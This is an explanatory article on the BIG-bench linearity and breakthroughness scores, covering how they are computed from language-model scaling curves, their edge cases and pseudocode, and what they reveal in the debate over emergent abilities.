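# The BIG-bench linearity and breakthroughness scores for language model scaling curves

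## What the two scores were made to measure

Linearity and breakthroughness are two numbers that summarise how performance on a test task changes as language models get larger. The 2022 paper on BIG-bench, a large collection of such tasks, introduced both scores. Linearity is meant to be high when performance climbs steadily with model size, and breakthroughness is meant to be high when performance stays low over most of the sizes and then jumps. The scores matter mostly because of a debate over "emergent abilities", which is about whether language models acquire some skills abruptly as they get larger. Later studies used breakthroughness as evidence in that debate.

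### BIG-bench

BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, has 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors from 132 institutions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists the tasks' subjects as biology, physics, common-sense reasoning, logic puzzles and social bias. A team of human experts also went through the tasks to check the problems and provide a human baseline.

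Many of the tasks are short and a little odd. In one of them, date understanding, the model reads that yesterday was April 30, 2021, and has to pick today's date from five options. In another, it reads "They did not condescend to go" and has to say whether they went. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) reprints both questions. Other tasks offer no options, so the model has to write out the answer, for instance by unscrambling a word. The prompt often contains a few solved examples, called "shots", before the real question.

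The original BIG-bench study tested many models. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the benchmark's 450 authors, mentions OpenAI's GPT models as well as dense and sparse transformers. Sparse transformers use only part of the network on each input. The models had from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), BIG-bench and a harder subset of 23 tasks, BIG-Bench Hard, then served for several years as standard tests of general reasoning. The two scores come from the original benchmark, and most of the curves researchers have applied them to are from models dating from 2022 or earlier.

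### Families, curves and metrics

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer built and trained in the same way, though sometimes only approximately. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Google's LaMDA family has thirteen sizes, but its 29-billion-parameter model was trained on 132 billion tokens and its 137-billion-parameter model on 674 billion. A jump at the top of LaMDA's range may therefore come partly from the extra text, not only from the extra parameters.

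A scaling curve plots the performance of one model family on one task, under one scoring rule, with the models ordered by size. The change in performance from one size to the next is an increment, so GPT-3's eight models give seven increments, while Google's PaLM, with three sizes in the same list, gives two. Both scores depend only on the performance values and their order, so parameter counts matter only for ordering the models.

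A metric is the rule for marking the answers, and three metrics recur in work on these scores. Two of them are all-or-nothing. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, define exact string match as 1 if the model's output matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise. If the question is 100 plus 278, an answer of 378 gets 1, while 376 and −9.34 both get 0. The contrast between those two wrong answers comes from Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Performance on the whole task is the average over all the questions.

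Multiple choice grade is 1 if a model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. In one BIG-bench question, the model has to pick the verb from the four words in "The grilshaws bolheavened whincely". If a model gives the correct answer, "bolheavened", 34%, "grilshaws" 36%, "whincely" 20% and "The" 10%, the grade is 0. If a slightly larger model gives "bolheavened" 36% and "grilshaws" 34%, with the other two unchanged, the grade is 1, even though each of those probabilities changed by only two percentage points.

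The Brier score changes only slightly with that small movement. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Lower is better, and the smaller model scores 0.615 while the larger one scores 0.575. Uniform guessing among four options gives 0.75, which *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) identifies as the best possible result for a predictor that ignores the question. The same paper notes that the probabilities on the wrong options also affect the score. If the larger model kept 36% on "bolheavened" but spread the remaining 64% evenly over the other three words, its Brier score would improve to 0.546 even though the right answer would be no more likely than before.

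Lower Brier scores are better, so computing linearity or breakthroughness from raw Brier scores gives a negative result for a model family that improves. Schaeffer and colleagues plot the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.

### Steady tasks and sudden ones

On most BIG-bench tasks, performance rose smoothly and predictably with model size. On others, it stayed near zero over a range of sizes and then rose sharply. The BIG-bench researchers called this "breakthrough" behaviour, according to Quanta Magazine.

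Modified arithmetic is the standard example of the second kind. It tests addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. In Wei and colleagues' plots, the performance of both GPT-3 and LaMDA stays close to zero while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude. It then rises sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. The jumps are similar but occur at quite different sizes, so there is no single size at which language models learn this task.

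*Artificial Scientific Discovery* gives a rough rule that tasks relying on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually, while breakthroughs appeared on tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle metrics. A scaling curve alone can't show whether a breakthrough comes from the structure of the task or from the way answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues later argued that the claimed jumps are likely due entirely to the choice of metric.

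Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey, name three tasks for which the BIG-bench authors reported high breakthroughness: figure-of-speech detection, periodic elements and modified arithmetic. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, also cite modified arithmetic as high in breakthroughness, and they give two tasks that the benchmark's authors marked as high in linearity, qa_wikidata and linguistic_mappings. Other researchers sorted some of the same tasks in their own way, and the labels don't always agree:

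| Task | Score reported by the BIG-bench authors, as later papers restate it | Label by Wei and colleagues, by eye | Group in Xia and colleagues, for OPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-of-speech detection | high breakthroughness | emergent | linearity |
| Periodic elements | high breakthroughness | smoothly increasing | neither group |
| Modified arithmetic | high breakthroughness | emergent | not tested |
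| qa_wikidata | high linearity | smoothly increasing | not tested |
| linguistic_mappings | high linearity | smoothly increasing | not tested |

Figure-of-speech detection appears here as both a breakthrough task and a linear one. The labels can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Xia and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models from Meta, at six sizes and with two solved examples in the prompt, and a different family can produce a different curve on the same questions. Noise could also explain some of the difference. "High in breakthroughness" describes the curve for one task under one metric and one model family, so it shouldn't be treated as a permanent property of the task.

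The periodic elements task is a stranger case because Wei and colleagues also used BIG-bench results. But they gave each task one label across several model families, so a task with a sharp jump in one family and gentle slopes in the others still got a single label.

### What "emergent" means

Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Berti and colleagues call this the most used definition in the academic literature. On the scaling curve for such an ability, performance stays near chance until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above chance.

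On their account, therefore, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend from the small models. Breakthroughness captures the jump in this definition, but its calculation doesn't take random guessing into account. If a model family's accuracy rises from 25% to 60% on a task with four options, and from 0% to 35% on an open-ended task, with identical increments along the way, both curves get the same breakthroughness. Someone who wants to know whether the small models were merely guessing has to look up the chance level separately.

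### Why a number, and what it compares

Scaling curves can also be classified by eye instead of by score. Wei and colleagues did this for 210 BIG-bench tasks (the count varies slightly between papers), sorting each task as emergent, smoothly increasing, flat, or none of these. The last category was for curves that were too noisy or had no clear relation to model size. They concede that the sorting is "potentially subjective" because someone has to decide what counts as near-random, and they add that any rule of thumb would be subjective in the same way. As a precaution, two co-authors worked together and labeled a task emergent only when both were confident. This was reasonable, but the two did not judge independently, so it gives no estimate of how often a third person would disagree.

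Inspecting scaling curves by eye is also slow. After filtering the BIG-bench records, Ye and colleagues still had 56,143 results, covering 313 subtasks, six model families and five settings for the number of solved examples. That allows for up to 9,390 separate curves, even with only one performance metric. Alternative metrics add many more. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the total at around a million combinations, but those factors multiply to about 88,000, and the true number must be lower still because some metrics, such as gender bias scores, suit only a few tasks. Even so, at ten seconds a plot, one person would need about 244 hours to inspect 88,000 plots. A formula can score them all in moments and treats every curve alike. Someone still has to choose the score above which a curve counts as a breakthrough,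 but other people can see and dispute that cut-off more easily than a separate judgement about each plot.

Both scores start with the gap between the highest and lowest performance on the curve. The gap is negative if the highest performance comes from a smaller model than the lowest. Each score is this gap divided by a typical increment, which is calculated differently for the two scores.

Linearity divides a curve's total range by a kind of average increment that gives large increments more weight. One big jump raises this average and lowers the score, while the same progress in even steps keeps the score high. Breakthroughness divides the range by the median size of the increments, ignoring their direction, so a score of 50 means that the range is fifty times the median. If a GPT-3 curve has six tiny increments and one enormous one, the median is tiny and the score is large.

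The two scores find curves with the right general shape with little computation. Xia and colleagues describe the two target patterns as performance that rises reliably with model size and performance that stays low until the model reaches a critical size. The scores' two divisors were meant to distinguish these patterns.

Researchers have since used the scores mainly to count possible emergent abilities and to select curves for closer study. Schaeffer and colleagues renamed breakthroughness the "emergence score" and computed it across BIG-bench to find out under which metrics possible emergent abilities show up. Xia and colleagues used both scores, along with a check by eye, to choose 12 tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern, and then followed those tasks through the training of the OPT models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*,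 trained small models on the same task from hundreds of random seeds and used the scores to pick the seed with the steadiest curve and the seed with the sharpest jump. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values and the order of the data.

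## Computing the scores from a list of results

Both scores need only one performance number per model, and with six or eight models the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

1. Choose one task, one metric and one model family, and write down each model's performance.
2. Put the models in order of size, smallest first.
3. Subtract each model's performance from that of the next larger model. These differences are the increments.
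4. Subtract the lowest performance from the highest. Keep the result positive if the highest belongs to a larger model than the lowest, and make it negative otherwise. This is the signed range, I(y).
5. Square the increments. The square root of their mean is the root mean square, and the square root of their median is the root median square.
6. Divide the signed range by the root mean square to get linearity, and by the root median square to get breakthroughness.

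Zhao and colleagues restate the BIG-bench definitions in an appendix. With $y_i$ as the performance of the $i$-th model in order of size, linearity $L$ and breakthroughness $B$ are

$$L = \frac{I(y)}{\text{RootMeanSquare}(\{y_{i+1} - y_i\}_i)} \qquad B = \frac{I(y)}{\text{RootMedianSquare}(\{y_{i+1} - y_i\}_i)}$$

$$I(y) = \operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)$$

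Here $\arg\max$ is the position of the highest performance in the ordered list, and $\arg\min$ is the position of the lowest. The sign function turns the difference between the two positions into +1, −1 or 0. The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues print for their emergence score is the same as the one for $B$.

Xia and colleagues print a third version, which needs correcting before use. Their sign term subtracts $\arg\max$ from itself, which would make every score zero, so the second $\arg\max$ must be a misprint for $\arg\min$. They also square a quantity $z_i$ and divide by $n$ without defining either. Going by the other two papers, $z_i$ is the increment and $n$ should be the number of increments. Taking $n$ to be the number of models would inflate the linearity of a six-model curve by about 10%.

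### Preparing the list

Mistakes are easier to make in the first two steps than in the algebra. The prompt settings, including the number of solved examples, and the details of the metric must stay the same across the family. Xia and colleagues, for instance, pick the answer option with the highest probability after adjusting for its length. Without that adjustment, they could pick a different option, and mixing the two rules within one curve would create increments unrelated to model size.

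Each model should also appear only once, because a duplicate adds an increment of zero. If the largest model in a perfectly steady six-model family appears twice, linearity rises from 5 to 5.48. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a paper that measures when tasks emerge during training, describes removing rows that repeat a final model's results and reading the labels of training checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as numbers.

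A program also needs to read model sizes as numbers before sorting them. Suppose four models labelled 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B have accuracies of 0, 2, 10 and 60%. The correct breakthroughness is 60 divided by 8, or 7.5. If the program sorts the labels as text, the order becomes 1.3B, 175B, 350M, 6.7B, and the accuracies become 2, 60, 0, 10. The highest accuracy now comes before the lowest, so breakthroughness falls to −1.03, even though accuracy rises with model size.

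### Two worked examples

Suppose two model families, each with six sizes, take the same test. The first family's score rises by 20 percentage points with each increase in size, while the second's barely changes until the largest model.

| Step | Steady family | Family with a late jump |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, smallest model first | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 90 |
| Increments | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1, −1, 2, −1, 88 |
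| Squared increments | 400, 400, 400, 400, 400 | 1, 1, 4, 1, 7,744 |
| Signed range | 100 | 89 |
| Mean of the squares | 400 | 1,550.2 |
| Root mean square | 20 | 39.37 |
| Median of the squares | 400 | 1 |
| Root median square | 20 | 1 |
| Linearity | 5 | 2.26 |
| Breakthroughness | 5 | 89 |

In the steady family every increment is the same, so the mean and the median agree and both scores are 5.

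In the other family, the last increment contributes 7,744 to a sum of squares of 7,751, so it almost entirely determines the root mean square. It does not affect the median. The squares in order are 1, 1, 1, 4 and 7,744, and the middle one is 1.

Writing the performances as fractions (0.01, 0.02 and so on) would change neither score, because the range and the increments shrink together.

### When the median is zero

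The second example has a finite breakthroughness only because the small models' performances fluctuated a little. If the performances had been 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 60, four of the five increments would be zero, so the median would also be zero and breakthroughness would be 60 divided by zero, which is undefined. Linearity would still be defined, with a value of 2.24.

This is not rare. With an odd number of increments, the median is zero whenever more than half of them are zero, which means at least three of the five increments for six models, or four of the seven for GPT-3's eight models. Exact string match makes this likely on hard tasks, since several small models may get every answer wrong. A plateau at the top has the same effect. For example, performances of 0, 60, 100, 100, 100 and 100 give a median of zero, even though performance improved early.

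None of the three restated definitions has a rule for this case. A researcher can treat the score as infinite, drop the curve, or set a minimum value for the divisor. The table shows the result of each option for three invented curves.

| Rule | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as infinite | infinite | infinite | 89 |
| Drop the curve | no score | no score | 89 |
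| Divisor at least 0.1 points | 600 | 5 | 89 |
| Divisor at least 1 point | 60 | 0.5 | 89 |

Returning infinity gives a jump of 60 points the same score as a jump of half a point, which is a single correct answer on a 200-question test. Dropping the curve avoids this but discards the cleanest jumps. A floor on the denominator separates the large jump from the small one, but the choice of floor also determines whether the first curve ranks above or below the third. Returning infinity with a visible warning seems the least bad option, provided that someone then checks the size of the jump.

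Published scores are hard to compare without knowing which rule the researchers used. Schaeffer and colleagues plot emergence scores for all BIG-bench tasks on an axis labelled from 0 to 600, which cannot show an infinite score. It is unclear from their definition whether they dropped curves with infinite scores, capped them or had none. Xia and colleagues released their analysis code, and their README lists a notebook, analysis_section3.ipynb, that plots the linearity and breakthroughness tasks, but it gives no rule for zero medians or ties.

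Rounding in the computer can also turn a zero increment into a tiny nonzero one. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 plus 0.2 differs from 0.3 by about 0.00000000000000006, so two models that both score 0.3 may appear to differ if a program computes their scores from different sums. If that increment is the median, a range of 0.6 gives a breakthroughness of about ten quadrillion. Treating any difference smaller than, say, a billionth as zero prevents this.

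### Flat curves and ties

If every model performs identically, the range and both divisors are zero, so neither score is defined. Leaving the scores undefined and counting the flat curves separately is cleaner than setting both to zero, because the scores don't approach zero as a curve flattens. A family that climbs from 10% to 10.5% in five equal steps gets 5 on both, the same as a family that climbs from 0% to 100% in five equal steps. Zero would therefore be a value the researcher chose, and it would lower any average taken over many tasks.

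Ties for the highest or lowest performance usually don't affect the sign of the range. In the late-jump example, the first and third models both score 1%, but both are smaller than the model that scores 90%, so the signed range is positive whichever one is used. A tie makes the sign ambiguous only when one tied model is smaller than the model at the opposite extreme and another is larger.

A tie for the lowest performance can leave the signs of both scores ambiguous. With performances of 10, 40, 30, 20, 15 and 10, the second model has the highest performance, and the first and last tie for the lowest. Linearity is 1.98 and breakthroughness is 3 if the first model is treated as the lowest, but they are −1.98 and −3 if the last one is. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, returns the first position in a tie, so a program that relies on it will give the positive scores without warning.

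The same rule gives the opposite sign when the curve is upside down. With performances of 40, 10, 20, 30, 35 and 40, the first model counts as the highest and the scores are negative. In both families the largest model does as well as the smallest, so neither sign means much. The choice of how to break ties should at least be explicit, as it is in *Coupled Scaling*, which takes the earliest position when several share the steepest rise. That paper also leaves the time at which a task reaches a threshold undefined if the model never reaches it.

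### An even number of increments

If the number of increments is odd, such as five, the median is the middle value. If it is even, the usual convention is to average the two middle values. The formula takes the median of the squared increments, so with an even number it averages the two middle squares and then takes the square root.

Taking the median of the absolute increments, without squaring them, gives the same scores if the number of increments is odd but can give different ones if it is even. Suppose five models have performances of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 61. The absolute increments are 0, 0, 1 and 60. The two middle squares are 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, and its square root is 0.71, so breakthroughness is 86. The median of the absolute increments is 0.5, which would give 122. Skipping the squaring never gives a score of smaller magnitude than the formula does, and the magnitude is at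 most the square root of two, about 1.41, times as large.

The median function in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, returns the lower of the two middle values instead of their average. On the same curve it returns zero, which makes breakthroughness infinite. One model family can therefore score 86, 122 or infinity, depending on how the code computes the median.

The number of increments is sometimes even. Zhao and colleagues train models on an addition task at seven widths, which gives six increments, and on a counting task at five depths, which gives four.

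Linearity and breakthroughness are always equal for a family with only two increments, such as PaLM, because the median of two squares is their mean. Performances of 0, 1 and 61 give 1.44 for both scores, even though nearly all of the improvement comes in the second step. With two models there is only one increment, and both scores are either 1 or −1 if performance changed.

### Metrics where lower is better

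Token edit distance is roughly the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, so, like the Brier score, it is lower for better models. If six models have distances of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, both scores are −5. Putting a minus sign in front of every distance, as Schaeffer and colleagues do in their plots, would change both scores to 5.

Subtracting each distance from a constant works equally well. Taking reciprocals also makes higher values better, but it is unsuitable because it changes the shape of the curve. The six values become 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, with the largest increment at the end. Linearity drops to 3.47 and breakthroughness doubles to 10, although the models and their outputs are unchanged.

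A program that computes scores for the whole benchmark needs a setting for each metric that specifies whether higher or lower values are better. Otherwise, a negative score could mean either that a model family got worse or that it improved on a metric where lower is better. The 39 metrics in Schaeffer and colleagues' plot include two where lower is presumably better, bias_level and gender_bias_score.

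### Model sizes count only as an order

The formulas use model sizes only to order the models, so the increment between two consecutive models has the same weight whether the size doubles or grows 25-fold.

This matters because developers rarely space their models evenly. Schaeffer and colleagues list four GPT-3 sizes that OpenAI offered through its API in March 2023: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The sizes increase by factors of about 3.7, 5.2 and 26. On the logarithmic axis that researchers usually use for scaling curves, the last increase covers more than half of the distance between the smallest and largest models.

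Suppose performance on a task rises by exactly 20 points for every tenfold increase in model size, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The three increments are 11.4, 14.2 and 28.3 points, because the last step in size is the largest. Three equal increments would give 3 for both scores, but these give a linearity of 2.77 and a breakthroughness of 3.79. The two scores differ only because of the sizes OpenAI chose.

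Small experiments have the same problem in reverse. When Zhao and colleagues vary the width of their addition models, the first step doubles it, from 64 to 128, and the last adds a fifth, from 640 to 768. Their first and last depth steps have the same proportions, going from one layer to two and from ten to twelve. A sharp rise over the first step may therefore reflect a larger relative change in the model than the same rise over the last step.

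*Coupled Scaling* states that its own emergence measures don't weight checkpoints by spacing, so readers know how to interpret them. Dividing each increment by the logarithm of the size ratio would give equal values for a straight line on a logarithmic axis. That would be a reasonable measure of steepness, but it would be a different score whose values couldn't be compared with published ones. A simpler precaution is to list the model sizes next to the scores.

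### Pseudocode

The procedure below keeps the original formulas. It returns an infinite breakthroughness when the median is zero, except for flat curves, whose scores it leaves undefined. If several positions tie for the maximum or minimum, it uses the first and warns if the tie affects the sign.

```text
function scaling_scores(results, higher_is_better):
    # results: one (model size, performance) pair per model
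    tol = 0.000000001
    sort results by size, as numbers
    y = the performances, in that order
    if y has fewer than 2 values:
        return undefined, undefined, "too few models"
    if not higher_is_better:
        y = -y

    d = [y[i+1] - y[i] for each neighbouring pair]
    replace every d with |d| <= tol by 0
    if every d is 0:
        return undefined, undefined, "flat curve"

    high = positions where y is within tol of max(y)
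    low  = positions where y is within tol of min(y)
    sign = +1 if first(high) > first(low), otherwise -1
    warnings = []
    if last(high) > first(low) and first(high) < last(low):
        add "tie decides the sign" to warnings

    I = sign * (max(y) - min(y))
    L = I / sqrt(mean of d squared)

    m = median of d squared    # even count: average the middle two
    if m is 0:
        B = sign * infinity
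        add "zero median" to warnings
    else:
        B = I / sqrt(m)

    return L, B, warnings
```

For the late-jump family, the function returns a linearity of 2.26 and a breakthroughness of 89, without a warning. For the results 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 60, it returns a linearity of 2.24 and an infinite breakthroughness, and warns that the median is zero. The tolerance of a billionth is far smaller than the value of one question on any realistic test, so it removes rounding errors without hiding a real difference between models.

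## Reading the scores: which curves each one rewards

A linearity of 2.4 is low for a family of six models and impossible for a family of three, because the possible values depend on the number of increments, $m$, which is one fewer than the number of models.

### The limits of linearity

For any curve that isn't flat, $|L|$ lies between 1 and $m$. The lower limit holds because no increment can exceed the range, so the root mean square of the increments can't either. Linearity has size 1 only if every increment spans the full range, as when performance alternates between 10% and 50% with each change in model size.

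Linearity is at most $m$, the number of increments. A curve gets from its lowest point to its highest through its increments, so its range is at most the sum of their sizes, which is $m$ times their mean size. The mean size is never larger than the root mean square, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the range is at most $m$ times the root mean square. Linearity reaches $m$ only when all the increments are equal in size and go in the same direction.

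A curve that never falls has a higher minimum $L$. Its range is the sum of its increments, and the square of a sum of non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares. The squared range is therefore at least $m$ times the mean squared increment, so $L$ is at least $\sqrt{m}$. It equals $\sqrt{m}$ when one increment accounts for the whole rise and the others are zero.

$$1 \le |L| \le m \quad \text{(any curve that is not flat)} \qquad\qquad \sqrt{m} \le L \le m \quad \text{(a curve that never falls)}$$

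| Family | Models | $m$ | $L$ for one clean jump | $L$ for a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| OPT, as tested by Xia and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 2.24 | 5 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 7 | 2.65 | 7 |
| LaMDA | 13 | 12 | 3.46 | 12 |

A positive linearity below $\sqrt{m}$ proves that performance fell at some point as the models grew. For example, a linearity of 3 is compatible with an unbroken rise in GPT-3, but in LaMDA it means that at least one model did worse than the next smaller one. This fits Zhao and colleagues' description of the low-linearity tasks in BIG-bench as having scaling curves that oscillate. A linearity well above $\sqrt{m}$ does not rule out a fall, because a curve can dip and still score that high.

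For rising curves, linearity is easier to interpret if it is squared and divided by $m$. The result, $L^2/m$, is the number of equal jumps that would produce the same linearity. It is 1 for a single clean jump and $m$ for a straight line. Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. The increments are 7 and 72 points, so linearity is 1.54 and $L^2/m$ is 1.19. By this measure, the improvement was only slightly more spread out than a single jump.

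### Why a large jump raises breakthroughness

Breakthroughness is also at least 1 in absolute value, since the median increment can't be larger than the range either. But it has no upper limit, because the median can be arbitrarily small while the range stays the same.

The table below shows how a jump affects the two scores. The five smaller models always have performances of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and only the largest model's performance changes.

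| Largest model | Last increment | $L$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 4.72 | 7 |
| 17 | 10 | 3.24 | 15 |
| 47 | 40 | 2.51 | 45 |
| 92 | 85 | 2.37 | 90 |

The median increment is 1 in every row, so each extra point for the largest model adds a point to the range without changing the divisor, and breakthroughness rises by 1. In linearity, the extra point also raises the divisor, which is the root mean square of the increments. Once the last increment is much larger than the others, the range is close to that increment, and the root mean square is close to that increment divided by $\sqrt{5}$. As the jump grows, linearity therefore falls towards $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, but stays above it.

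The median is unaffected by the size of large increments only as long as they are in the minority. With five increments, a curve can have two large jumps without any loss of breakthroughness, but a third makes the score collapse:

| Performance, smallest model first | Large jumps | $L$ | $L^2/m$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 92 | 1 | 2.37 | 1.12 | 90 |
| 2, 3, 48, 49, 50, 92 | 2 | 3.27 | 2.14 | 90 |
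| 2, 32, 33, 63, 64, 92 | 3 | 3.96 | 3.13 | 3.21 |

All three families climb from 2% to 92%. Linearity rises gradually as the progress spreads over more steps. Breakthroughness is the same for one jump and two, but is 28 times lower for the third family, because its typical increment is 28 points instead of 1. A high breakthroughness therefore shows that most increments were small compared with the range, but not that there was only one jump.

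### Dividing one score by the other

Both scores have the same numerator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\frac{B}{L} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of the squared increments}}{\text{median of the squared increments}}}$$

The ratio depends only on how unequal the increments are in size, not on the range or the direction of each increment. It is 1 for a straight line, but also for a curve that swings up and down by the same amount each time, so a ratio near 1 is not evidence of steady improvement unless linearity is also high.

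A few increments that are much larger than the rest raise the ratio, which is 38 for the family that ends with a jump of 85 points. The ratio can also fall below 1. With performances of 0, 30, 30, 60, 60 and 90, three of the five increments are 30 and two are zero. The zeros lower the mean but not the median, so breakthroughness is 3, linearity is 3.87 and the ratio is 0.77. This is the lowest possible ratio for six models, and for larger families it never falls below about 0.71.

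### Seven shapes compared

| Shape | Performance, smallest model first | $L$ | $B$ | $B/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10, 25, 40, 55, 70, 85 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Doubling | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 3.75 | 7.75 | 2.06 |
| Late jump | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 92 | 2.37 | 90 | 38.0 |
| Early jump | 2, 87, 88, 89, 90, 92 | 2.37 | 90 | 38.0 |
| Zigzag | 10, 50, 12, 52, 14, 54 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Decline | 85, 70, 55, 40, 25, 10 | −5 | −5 | 1 |
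| U-shape | 50, 30, 10, 20, 40, 60 | 2.71 | 2.50 | 0.92 |

Only a straight line gets the maximum linearity of 5, but lower scores are harder to interpret. The U-shaped curve has a higher linearity than the late-jump curve, even though the U-shaped family loses 40 points before it recovers and the late-jump family never gets worse. The U-shaped curve's linearity is also above 2.24, so the test for a dip does not detect its dip.

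If a six-model curve never falls, at least three of its five increments equal or exceed the median increment, so its range is at least three times the median. A positive breakthroughness below 3 therefore also proves that performance fell somewhere. The U-shaped curve scores 2.50, which is enough to show that it fell.

These shapes all occur in real results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted the curves for 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them. They classed the other 28 as inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless or breakthrough. Inverse curves would generally get negative scores and trendless ones a linearity near zero, while breakthrough curves would usually get a high $B$.

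But a task can be "predictable" in their taxonomy without being high in linearity. They plot performance against the model's average prediction error on ordinary text, and call a task predictable if a simple transformation of that error puts the results close to a straight line. A curve with uneven increments in performance can pass this test if the models' errors are unevenly spaced too. Linearity depends only on the increments, so their unevenness would lower that curve's score.

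### Early jumps and late jumps

The early and late jumps get identical scores because reordering the increments of a curve that never falls changes neither score. The range of such a curve is the sum of its increments, and sums, means and medians don't depend on the order of their terms. The jump of 85 points could come at any of the five steps, and breakthroughness would still be 90.

Berti and colleagues illustrate breakthroughness with four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The range is 85 and the median increment is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5, which they argue still suggests a discontinuous jump. Reversing the order of the increments gives 5, 75, 85 and 90%, which also has a breakthroughness of 8.5. In that family the second model has already learned most of the task and the two larger ones add little, which most people would call saturation.

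Whether an early jump is a breakthrough depends on how smaller models score, and those models may not exist. Suppose a developer adds four smaller models to the early-jump family, and all of them score about 2%. The curve now has a long plateau followed by a jump, which is the pattern breakthroughness was meant to find. The curve would have much the same shape if the smaller models scored 0, 0, 1 and 1%. But a family whose smallest model is already close to the threshold has only one low score, which isn't enough to show that performance was flat before the jump.

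Wei and colleagues had a related problem when they sorted BIG-bench tasks by eye. They listed "arithmetic" among the tasks that fit none of their categories because it was emergent at 1 billion parameters, near the middle of the GPT-3 and LaMDA ranges. Their emergent categories were for tasks where performance jumped only with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA models, or with PaLM. Breakthroughness avoids this problem only because its calculation doesn't depend on where the jump occurs.

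Recording where the largest increment occurs, along with the score, distinguishes an early jump from a late one, as does looking at the plot. Xia and colleagues added a visual check because they found the two scores "not sufficient" for identifying scaling patterns.

### Curves that turn round

The sign of the two scores gives the right direction for a curve that mostly rises or mostly falls, but on a U-shaped curve, a one-point change in performance at one end can flip the sign.

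If five models, ordered from smallest to largest, score 60, 30, 10, 40 and 61%, the signed range is +51 because the lowest score (the third model's) comes before the highest (the fifth's). The squared increments are 900, 400, 900 and 441, their median is 670.5, and breakthroughness is +1.97. If the largest model instead scores 59%, the highest score is the smallest model's 60%, so the signed range becomes −50 and breakthroughness becomes −1.96. Linearity also changes sign, from +1.98 to −1.98.

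The two curves look almost identical on a plot. But neither score can take a value between −1 and 1, so a small change in performance that flips a score's sign changes the score by at least 2. Averaging makes this worse, because the mean of +1.97 and −1.96 is close to zero, a value that no scaling curve can have.

Breakthroughness has the same weakness on inverted-U curves, where its sign depends on which end is lower. Performances of 10, 40, 60, 30 and 11%, from the smallest model to the largest, give +1.96, although the largest model is barely better than the smallest and far worse than the third. If the largest model scores 9% instead of 11%, breakthroughness becomes −1.97.

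U-shaped curves do occur. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports one for small models that learn to count from one number to another. The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60. When Zhao and colleagues increased the width of four-layer models, average accuracy first fell and then rose. They also cite the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. A later study tested even larger models and found that performance on most of the winning tasks eventually rose again.

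For such a task, the sign of the score depends on which models have been tested so far. With only the three smallest models in the example, at 60, 30 and 10%, breakthroughness is −1.96. Adding the model at 40% gives −1.67, and then adding the one at 61% gives +1.97. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this variety of shapes as a major obstacle to forecasting how larger models will perform, since some tasks get worse and others get worse before they improve.

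Whether a curve turns at all can also depend on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that trained models on some of the same text collections and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Performance rose cleanly with scale in one study and went up and down in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. For curves like these, the plain difference in performance between the largest and smallest model is useful alongside the scores. In the five-model example, this difference is only +1 or −1, so the change of sign means little.

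### Shifting and stretching the performance scale

Switching from percentages to fractions leaves both scores unchanged. Adding a constant to every performance value also leaves them unchanged, because the range and increments stay the same. Each score is therefore the same for any two metrics when one is a shifted or stretched version of the other.

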